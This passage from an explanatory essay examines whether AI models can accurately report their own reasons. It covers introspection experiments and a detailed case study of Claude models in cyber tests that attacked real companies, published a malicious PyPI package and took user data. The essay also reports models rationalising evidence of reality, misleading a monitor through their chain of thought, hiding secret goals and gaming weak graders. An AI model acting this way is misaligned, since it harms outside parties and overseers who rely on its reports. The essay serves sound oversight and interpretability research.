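Yet probes on two of the models distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. One model stated lower confidence in its answer when Ferrara had altered its computation, so some of this information reached its output. But its yes-or-no answer, which a user would read as the report, was the same every time. The models were smaller than Lindsey's and most of the changes didn't correspond to a recognisable concept, which may partly explain why the result is so much worse.

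In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published in September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how this information reaches the answer. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model for the position, or "none" if nothing had changed. When a concept had been injected, three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, well above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these rates probably overstate how well the models locate concepts in general.

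The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are units within a layer that each perform their own version of attention. A group of 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped choose the position. When the researchers gave the gate heads their values from an unaltered run, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the position.

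A model can therefore deny something even when it has the relevant information. The reverse error also occurred, at a rate that depended on the answer format. With no injection, the Llama model wrongly named a position in about 3% of trials when the labels were the letters A to J in order, and in about 87% when they were digits in shuffled order.

Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that such a task may require little. They altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. Early in training, a probe could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered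 at the chance rate of 11.1%. By the end of that training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

The probe did better than chance even before training, when the network's weights were random. An injection evidently leaves a mark that is easy to detect, and the model gradually learns to use it. The injected vectors were also four times as large as a typical hidden state. Detecting such a mark is weak evidence that a model could report the subtler influences on an ordinary decision.

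In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied something closer to a reason. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The model never saw these preferences stated. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, how much weight each character gave to each feature.

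Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe the preferences. As with the sum of 36 and 59, learning to do something was separate from learning to describe it, but here the model's descriptions eventually came to match its choices closely.

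Atkinson and colleagues then compared the trained components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing. Their similarity was 0.34 in versions of the model that reported accurately and 0.08 in versions that didn't. This is good evidence that an accurate report can use the same components as the behaviour it describes. But the reports concerned lasting preferences that shaped thousands of choices. An agent with this ability might correctly report that it tends to favour speed over caution and still not know why it deleted a particular folder.

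### Asking for a number

Some researchers ask models to rate their states on a scale, as Szeider did with distress. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings measure. They trained probes for four states, including happiness and focus, in eight models and used them in 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At each turn, they asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9. They read the probe during the reply before the question and again as the model began its rating.

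Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its reading after an ordinary next message. Asking how long the previous reply had been caused a shift of the same size, so the content of the question hardly mattered. The ratings followed the shifted state more closely than the state before the question. Where ratings and probe readings were positively and significantly related, the reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings on average, while the reading before it explained 2.0%.

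The ratings depended on something inside the model. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along the direction that a probe measured, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any other state's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. For instance, a happiness rating might follow the interest probe more closely than the happiness probe.

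The probes are imperfect, and the models had between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Larger models may do better, though size brought no clear improvement on these points within that range. If a neutral question about length can change a model's internal state this much, an angry user's accusation may well do so too. Even an answer grounded in the agent's internal state could then describe its state during the accusation rather than during the deletion.

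### When the hidden state leads to deletions

The closest laboratory counterpart to "I panicked" comes from a study of pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the hidden states of several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Adding it made specially trained models more likely to choose harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested whether models report this state. Calling this state pain doesn't imply that the models feel anything.

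The state strongly affected behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. With the pain direction added, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness direction. A probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the models began their reports.

The models nevertheless didn't report it. In the main experiment, Ferrara added the pain direction while the model worked on a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed and, if so, what. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question, at about the original strength, made little difference, and no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials.

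"Pain" may not be the best name for the state. When Ferrara asked another model, Llama, to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none for physical pain. A model might therefore be right not to choose "pain" from a list. But in all 17,640 of its reports, the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed, whichever direction Ferrara had added.

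Some smaller models did name pain after choosing a harmful action. Ferrara compared their reports when the pain direction was restored in the earlier part of the conversation with their reports when they had only the text. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to stop denying feelings named pain in 35.8% of reports with the direction restored and 57.4% with the text alone. These reports fail the grounding condition because they were more common without the state they described. The model seems to have read what it had done and inferred how it must have felt. An agent that reads about a deletion it made and says "I panicked" could be making the same kind of inference.

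### Questions about an earlier state

In most of the experiments with positive results, a researcher plants a state in the model and asks about it immediately, while it is still present or has left a strong trace. Someone who asks about a mishap is asking about an earlier decision that nobody planted. A few experiments test reports of earlier states, and their results are mixed.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one turn of a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it in the next. The model could detect it only from what remained in its stored hidden states. With a plain question, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might be able to read its earlier states, the probability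 rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

So the model had kept information about its earlier state, but the plain question didn't reveal it. After an injection, readings from the middle and later layers strongly favoured "yes", but the signal weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. The model also picked the injected concept from a list of nine far more often than chance in the best setting, though it never picked "cats" or "bread".

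The effect of the wording is hard to predict, so nobody could know in advance which wording would get an accurate answer from a particular agent. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well, and adding meaningless filler text made it work even better. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

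One of Lindsey's experiments used a question even closer to the one people ask after a mishap. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". The researcher then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it said the word was an accident. But when the researcher went back and injected "bread" into its hidden states before the forced reply, it more often said it had meant to.

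Injecting an unrelated word didn't have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" only after the forced reply. The model must therefore have used its earlier hidden states to judge whether it had intended the word. This is the best evidence that a model's answer about a past action can be based on its state before that action.

The answer was still wrong about the cause, because the researcher had inserted the word into the model's response. The model also made up a reason for thinking of bread. An agent could likewise correctly detect a thought of deleting a folder in its earlier states and then invent the reason for it.

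In Ferrara's first study, models also answered questions after finishing a task, and again did no better than chance. The main questions in the pain study also came one turn after the state. These negative results come from smaller models than Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old. Lindsey found that the two most capable models did best, so current models may do better than any of these figures suggest.

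All of these experiments test a model's reports about a single concept or disturbance in a recent turn of a short conversation. An agent may issue fifty more commands before anyone discovers a deletion, and by then the software may have replaced the original text with a summary. Its reason for the deletion may also be more complicated than a single concept. For example, it may have believed that a folder was a copy and therefore safe to delete.

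A more relevant experiment would plant a belief like that at a known step of a long session, remove the injection, and let the agent continue. The researcher would then ask the agent about the decision after one, ten and fifty more steps, and compare its answers with those of another model that had only the transcript. If the agent named the planted belief more often than the other model did, its account would contain information that an investigator couldn't get from the transcript.

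## What did Anthropic find when it checked its model's account of a real incident?

In 2026 Anthropic came close to running that experiment by accident. Several Claude models were taking security tests that ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The models were falsely told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they attacked real organisations. Anthropic first explained the attacks by what the models had said they believed. It then tested that explanation and withdrew it six weeks after giving it.

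### The July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a made-up scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The instructions didn't specify which systems were out of bounds.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents:

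- Claude Mythos 5, deployed in June, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and took user data.
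- An internal research model lost contact with its target, went looking elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic wrote that the models believed these systems were part of a simulation, and called that belief arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the models themselves behave. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the explanation that the open connection led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

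This explanation had much stronger evidence behind it than "I panicked", because it came from the models' chain of thought before each action. But it still depended on assuming that the models held the beliefs they wrote down and that those beliefs caused the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, retracts this. The company wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. (The September report also adds a fourth incident, involving an early version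 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.)

### What the model wrote as it worked

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at around action 30 of about 1,880, and from then on it mostly called what it found a simulation. At action 81 it wrote that a website's defences against bots looked like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that a real upload would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

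So far this fits the July explanation, in which the model considered the crucial question and got it wrong. On a closer reading, some passages fit less well. Five times, Mythos 5 saw a sign that the environment was real and noted that its next step would work either way. It also never tested this systematically, whereas the internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to deliberate about and test whether its internet was real. The five remarks are weak evidence of indifference to harm, though, because Mythos 5 made none of them while considering a harmful action.

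Anthropic calls the chain of thought useful but imperfect, since models don't put everything into it. The incident exposed another weakness, that the reasoning can persuade whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran a language-model monitor over the recorded sessions, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the statements about a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written that it had noticed the harm.

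### The same evidence outside the session

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had explained away. It showed fresh instances of the model each tool output from the session (the result of an action, such as a web page or an error message), one at a time and without the preceding text. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original chain of thought, Anthropic found only three cases in which the model clearly made that judgement.

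The report gives those three cases as 1% of all actions. Three out of roughly 1,880 would be about 0.2%, so the percentage seems to refer to a smaller set of about 270. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers asked the fresh instances whether each output was real, but nobody had asked the model in the session. In 27% of cases, that model took no position in its chain of thought. It is fairer to compare the 79% with the 72% of cases in which the original reasoning described the output as part of the simulation. Fresh instances can have said that of at most 21%.

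That is still a very large difference. Whether it amounts to bias depends on what the model was entitled to assume, and here the missing context matters. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}$$

where *E* is a tool output. Suppose an output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A fresh instance that starts at even odds should then put the chance of reality at 80%. An instance whose instructions say there is no internet might reasonably start at 1%, and the same output takes it only to about 4%. The two instances would disagree without either being biased.

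However, the instructions stop being a good excuse after a few outputs. Four independent outputs of that strength would raise the second instance's estimate from 1% to 72%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than four. The outputs may not have been independent, though, since anyone able to build a convincing copy of one website could build others. A cleaner experiment would give the fresh instances the original instructions along with each output. If they still judged most outputs real, the false instruction could not explain the gap.

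The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. Part of the difference from Mythos 5 comes from choosing a period when the research model was actively debating the question.

### Interrupting the session with a question

The July report had relied on what the models wrote unprompted. For the September report, the researchers also questioned the models. They cut off the recorded session at a chosen point, added a message as if a person had interrupted the test, and collected the model's answer. They asked each question in a separate copy of the session, so no answer could influence another. A user questioning an agent about a deleted database can do so at only one point in the session, usually the end.

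One question was whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The correct answer was yes from action 30 onwards. The table gives approximate readings from Anthropic's chart of Mythos 5's answers.

| Point in the session | Answers acknowledging real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the upload (about action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Up to about action 170 | 60% |
| By action 250 | 15% |
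| From there to the first compaction (about action 870) | 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including publication of the package | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction (about action 1690) | 40%, settling at 30% |

The answers got worse as the session went on, even though the model was collecting more evidence that the internet was real. Someone who asked just after the package went live would almost always have heard a denial, but after the second compaction they would have heard an admission about a third of the time, although the systems were just as real. A compaction summary can state a mistaken premise as fact or omit it entirely. Anthropic notes the sudden changes in the answers but doesn't explain them.

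The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded, which Anthropic lists as the method's most significant limitation. For example, "What's going on?" often drew a different response from a direct question about the real internet. Even similar questions gave very different results. In a separate experiment, the researchers re-ran the session from points just before the model committed to the upload and asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems. With the evidence unedited, the model said they might in 10% of cases. Either its answers swung from 10% to 88% within a few actions, or they depended heavily on details of the set-up.

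Telling the model who would read its answer had a clearer effect. When the model was told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, and the answers did become more accurate. But a promise of secrecy also implies that there is something to hide, which might itself lead the model to express more doubts. One could check by giving the same assurance in a test that really is sealed off. If admissions of real-world harm doubled there too, the wording would be producing them. In either case, nearly three-quarters of the private answers still acknowledged no harm.

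The researchers also found that acknowledgements were slightly rarer just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive of rationalisation, and it would be hard to draw a stronger conclusion from it.

Sometimes Mythos 5 gave a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the estimate and wrote that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

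Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had a settled belief to report. It may instead have produced a new estimate each time, influenced by how the question was asked. If so, none of the answers was a lie, but all of them were weak evidence. Earlier experiments found that models tend to back down when a user presses them. Here pressing had the opposite effect, perhaps because admitting the risk would have meant giving up the task.

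### A correct answer can sit beside the wrong action

A separate incident shows how much a model's answers can differ from its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project owned by someone unconnected to its test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

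In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues resumed the session in a simulator from an edited compaction summary. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

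When a model says that an act would harm a real person, it may be right but may not have considered that harm while acting. Being asked may have prompted the thought for the first time. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the samples in which the model attacked.

Like Anthropic, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the results depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be harmed. When asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

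Anthropic also tested whether new evidence explained the drift in Mythos 5's answers. In 25 continuations of the attack, Anthropic asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged that the tool outputs pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 continuations, and supported a link in only one. A simulator had produced those outputs, which could in principle have made Mythos 5's answer reasonable, but only 9% of trajectories showed it considering that its tool results might be simulated.

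### Two models that answered differently

Claude Opus 4.7 called the company's website real in its chain of thought and did not rely on the idea of a simulation. When the researchers asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes in 89% of answers and no in none. It also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the system. When asked an open question, it usually suggested that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company.

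The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Opus 4.7 now conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. In one exchange it went from being 95% confident that it was authorised to saying that it should have stopped as soon as it reached a real system. The second answer shouldn't be read as a confession, because the question strongly suggested the answer and the model hadn't been hiding this view while it worked. When Anthropic re-ran key moments of the session, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. The model seems to have made this correct judgment only when somebody asked for it.

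The internal research model was the most forthcoming about its own reasoning. After it had deliberated at length and reached the wrong conclusion, the researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded the point at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also concluded that its environment was real.

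This was also a leading question, and a model inclined to agree with its user would say yes. But the comparison with fresh instances independently supports the admission, and the model didn't agree automatically, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers when asked about its own session.

Yet the admission doesn't require knowledge of what went on inside the model. Anthropic gave the recorded sessions to newer models as if they were their own work and asked about bias. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted bias 100% or nearly 100% of the time, though they hadn't written the reasoning. Like the second model in the `temp_old` folder example, they could judge the transcript only as readers. Admitting bias also doesn't mean a model will behave better. At the point where the research model had begun to engage its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always took the next step,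 as the original model had.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests a model's stated belief without relying on its honesty. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should make it attack less. So the researchers went back to two early points in its session, added signs that the environment was real or fake, and let the model continue for five turns.

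At the later point, just before the model committed to the upload, the signs of reality raised the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the test, stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, the rate of such actions also did not change significantly. In one re-run, the model wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

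This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, though it doesn't make the belief irrelevant. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to the upload in every re-run, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to be a model that would stop if it were certain the host was real but not if it only strongly suspected so, which is reckless even if its professed belief is sincere.

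Momentum from its own earlier actions may also have kept the model going. The researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A model's answer to a question asked immediately before an action may also hold only briefly.

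For Opus 4.7, the same kind of test largely supported the model's own account. It had said that the company was real and that it had permission, so proof of reality should make no difference and doubts about permission should. Anthropic found just that:

| What the researchers added | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
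| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

The test doesn't prove that a belief in authorisation drove the attack, because a model may obey a prohibition without having thought about permission. But unlike Mythos 5's account, this one led to a prediction that held.

In July, Anthropic compared the research model favourably with the other two because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding better. But when the researchers re-ran the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so its original restraint was closer to luck than to a trait of the model. If each further block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have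 about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

The research model's account of its situation nevertheless influenced its behaviour a good deal, at least when the researchers wrote that account for it. The model backed off in every re-run when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of re-runs with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated.

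Anthropic acknowledges that edited sessions and invented tool outputs can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly. Each re-run also begins with a long record of the model misbehaving, which may encourage further misbehavior. Language models did the grading, and there were too many verdicts for the researchers to check each one by hand, so they trust differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

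### What the interpretability tools added

The researchers also examined Mythos 5's hidden states for signs that it doubted its own statements. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely a hidden state resembles those that usually come before a given word. The model's text contained no hedging words such as "probably" or "perhaps", but states associated with such words appeared at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

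The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a hidden state into a paragraph describing it. Of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating that something was real. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page, but the description referred to a real one.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions can also be confabulated, so an investigator is checking one doubtful account against another. Even an accurate description may mean less than it seems to, because a hidden state could register that a web address is genuine without the model believing that the whole environment is. It would help to know how often the tool produces "real" for pages in an openly fictional exercise.

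The same tool detected signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate the text. The company considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, and they add little to what the resampling had already shown.

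### Is "biased reasoning" any better supported?

The September explanation is also an inference about what went on inside a model, but parts of it are well supported, and those parts refute the July claim. Mythos 5 interpreted evidence very differently in context than it did when shown the same evidence alone. Its answers moved further from the truth as evidence for the truth accumulated, and changing its stated view of the environment mostly did not change its actions.

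Calling the reasoning biased also suggests that it favored whatever let the model continue the task. Anthropic offers a competing explanation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would have produced many of the same misreadings even if the model had no bias towards continuing. In these incidents, assuming a simulation also let the model continue, so both explanations fit. A test in which the model had to stop if it concluded that the environment was simulated could distinguish them.

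Some of the existing evidence does suggest that the task biased the models' judgement of what was real. When the researchers showed the research model unmistakable proof that the systems it was targeting were real, it left them alone but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When they gave it a command for ending a broken test without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. At the UK institute, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, all of which favoured a simulation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model has less need of bad arguments when its conclusion is true.

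The claim that Mythos 5 knew its actions might be harmful has the weakest support. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. But it also says the early peak in the follow-up answers, when the model mostly acknowledged possible real-world effects, suggests that it "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". This infers what the model knew when it acted from its answers to questions. Anthropic had just withdrawn an inference of the same kind, one that favored the model. Anthropic writes that it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most of all its methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience is a reason to use them, but they are also the two methods that depend on the model knowing its reasons and reporting them truthfully.

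Anthropic was investigating its own product, though the revision went against its interest, because a configuration error is less embarrassing than misconduct by a model. The UK institute's findings provide outside support, but they concern a different incident, and the two groups shared and discussed their results as they worked.

No more independent check has appeared yet. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by 5 December 2026. Its recent reports on Anthropic deal with other matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that internal report. METR had wider access for its *Independent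 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but repeating the resampling would probably require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because the filters Anthropic tested on the recorded sessions all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens.

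## Can models be trained to give truthful accounts of their mistakes?

Anthropic needed six weeks and many re-runs to correct an explanation it had taken from its models' own words. Very few users could do the same after a mishap, so it would be very useful if models gave truthful accounts to begin with. Several groups have tried to train them to do this and have had real success, but mostly with a different kind of account from the one people want when they ask an agent why it deleted something.

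| What an agent might tell the user | What kind of account it is |
|---|---|
| "You told me not to delete anything, and I deleted a folder." | It admits that the agent broke a rule |
| "I often delete temporary files without checking whether a program needs them." | It describes a general tendency |
| "I deleted this folder because I took it for an old copy." | It explains one past act |

A model could learn to give any one of these accurately and still be poor at the other two.

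### Admitting that a rule was broken

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models to admit misbehaviour. The researchers applied it to a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message then tells the model to write a report on its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer followed each of them and notes any ambiguities or close calls.
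3. A separate grader scores the report for honesty alone, meaning how complete and accurate it is.
4. Training uses this score only to improve the model's reports. The score never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

Training encourages confession only because the confession and the task are rewarded separately. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and earns a point because the grader doesn't notice. If admitting the cheat could lose it that point, training would teach it to keep quiet. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns another for the admission. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained. However, confessing does nothing to discourage the cheating.

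In one published example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its chain of thought that its counts might not be exact. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In the published English version, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that the letter had failed the word-count instruction despite the labels.

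OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed would then be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests. Across five tests for invented facts, it invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of answers, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its inventions. But in another 11% of answers it confessed to inventing something when it hadn't, so more than one confession in five was false.

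Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state outright that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. They would like to add confessions to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and neither post announces a released product that uses it.

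Most failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That makes deception less of a worry, but many mishaps begin with a mistake the agent hasn't recognised. An agent that deleted a live folder, thinking it was an old copy, would list "delete only the old copy" among its instructions and report that it had complied.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found direct evidence that this kind of training depends on what the model takes to be true. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully told the user whether the answer was right. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told them to keep the goal confidential.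 When asked directly, the original model never admitted to having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always did, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases.

So training a model to admit small factual errors made it admit something quite different. The researchers then used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to call its wrong answers false removed most of the effect, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed they were, restored much of it. The training seems to make a model more likely to report what it already believes, which doesn't help with a mistake it hasn't noticed.

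The secret goal was also in the model's context throughout, so the model only had to stop concealing it. It reported the goal whether or not it had achieved it, and an investigator could easily take such an admission as proof of an act that never happened. The training didn't make the model pursue secret goals any less. (Chloe Li and colleagues cite Replit's agent as one that lied about deleting a database, though in the published chat it admitted the deletion.)

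### Could the reward teach persuasion instead?

In most real tasks, nobody has a definitive record of whether the model followed its instructions, so OpenAI's grader has to judge a confession by the evidence in it. This rewards convincing reports, and a model might learn to write those instead of true ones.

Barak and colleagues reply that the truth is usually the easiest thing to be convincing about. Let *a* be the probability that the grader accepts an honest admission, and *d* the probability that it accepts a false denial. Training favours honesty when

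$$a > d$$

A model that admits to cheating can point to the line where it cheated, so the grader needs to check only that line. To catch a false denial, the grader has to find the cheat without help. If, for example, a false denial succeeds half the time, honesty is the better strategy when the grader accepts admissions more often than that.

They also have experimental evidence. For tasks like the chef's letter, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader, poor at counting words, to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to give answers that fooled the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had failed an instruction. The grader was evidently better at confirming a miscount the model had reported than at finding one itself.

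This argument works for cheats that are easy to demonstrate, but it fails when *d* is high. Suppose a grader overlooks a subtle cheat 99% of the time and misunderstands an honest description of it 5% of the time. A denial then succeeds 99% of the time and an admission 95%, so training favours the denial. Developers could give the grader more time for each report. They could also plant opportunities to cheat in some tasks, so that they know what a full confession should contain.

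Those remedies would do little to make a model's account of its motives more truthful, because no record can confirm a motive such as panic. If training also rewarded accounts of motives, it would tend to reward whichever one sounded most plausible.

### Describing a general tendency

One way to rely less on how convincing an account sounds is to compare it with the model's behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ask a model in one conversation how it handles a certain kind of request, and in another they give it such a request. The model can't see either answer while writing the other. A score *φ* is high when the stated rule fits the response, and training tries to raise its average:

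$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\text{stated rule},\ \text{response})\right]$$

Suppose a model outputs the statement "I never help people open locks." An experimenter sends it four requests and compares its responses with that rule and with a more detailed one, "I help with locks unless the user wants to get into a place that isn't theirs."

| Request | Model's response | "I never help" predicts | The detailed rule predicts |
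|---|---|---|---|
| Open my own jammed filing cabinet | Helps | Refusal | Help |
| Describe lock-picking for my novel | Helps | Refusal | Help |
| Teach me lock-picking as a hobby | Helps | Refusal | Help |
| Get into my neighbour's house while she's away | Refuses | Refusal | Refusal |

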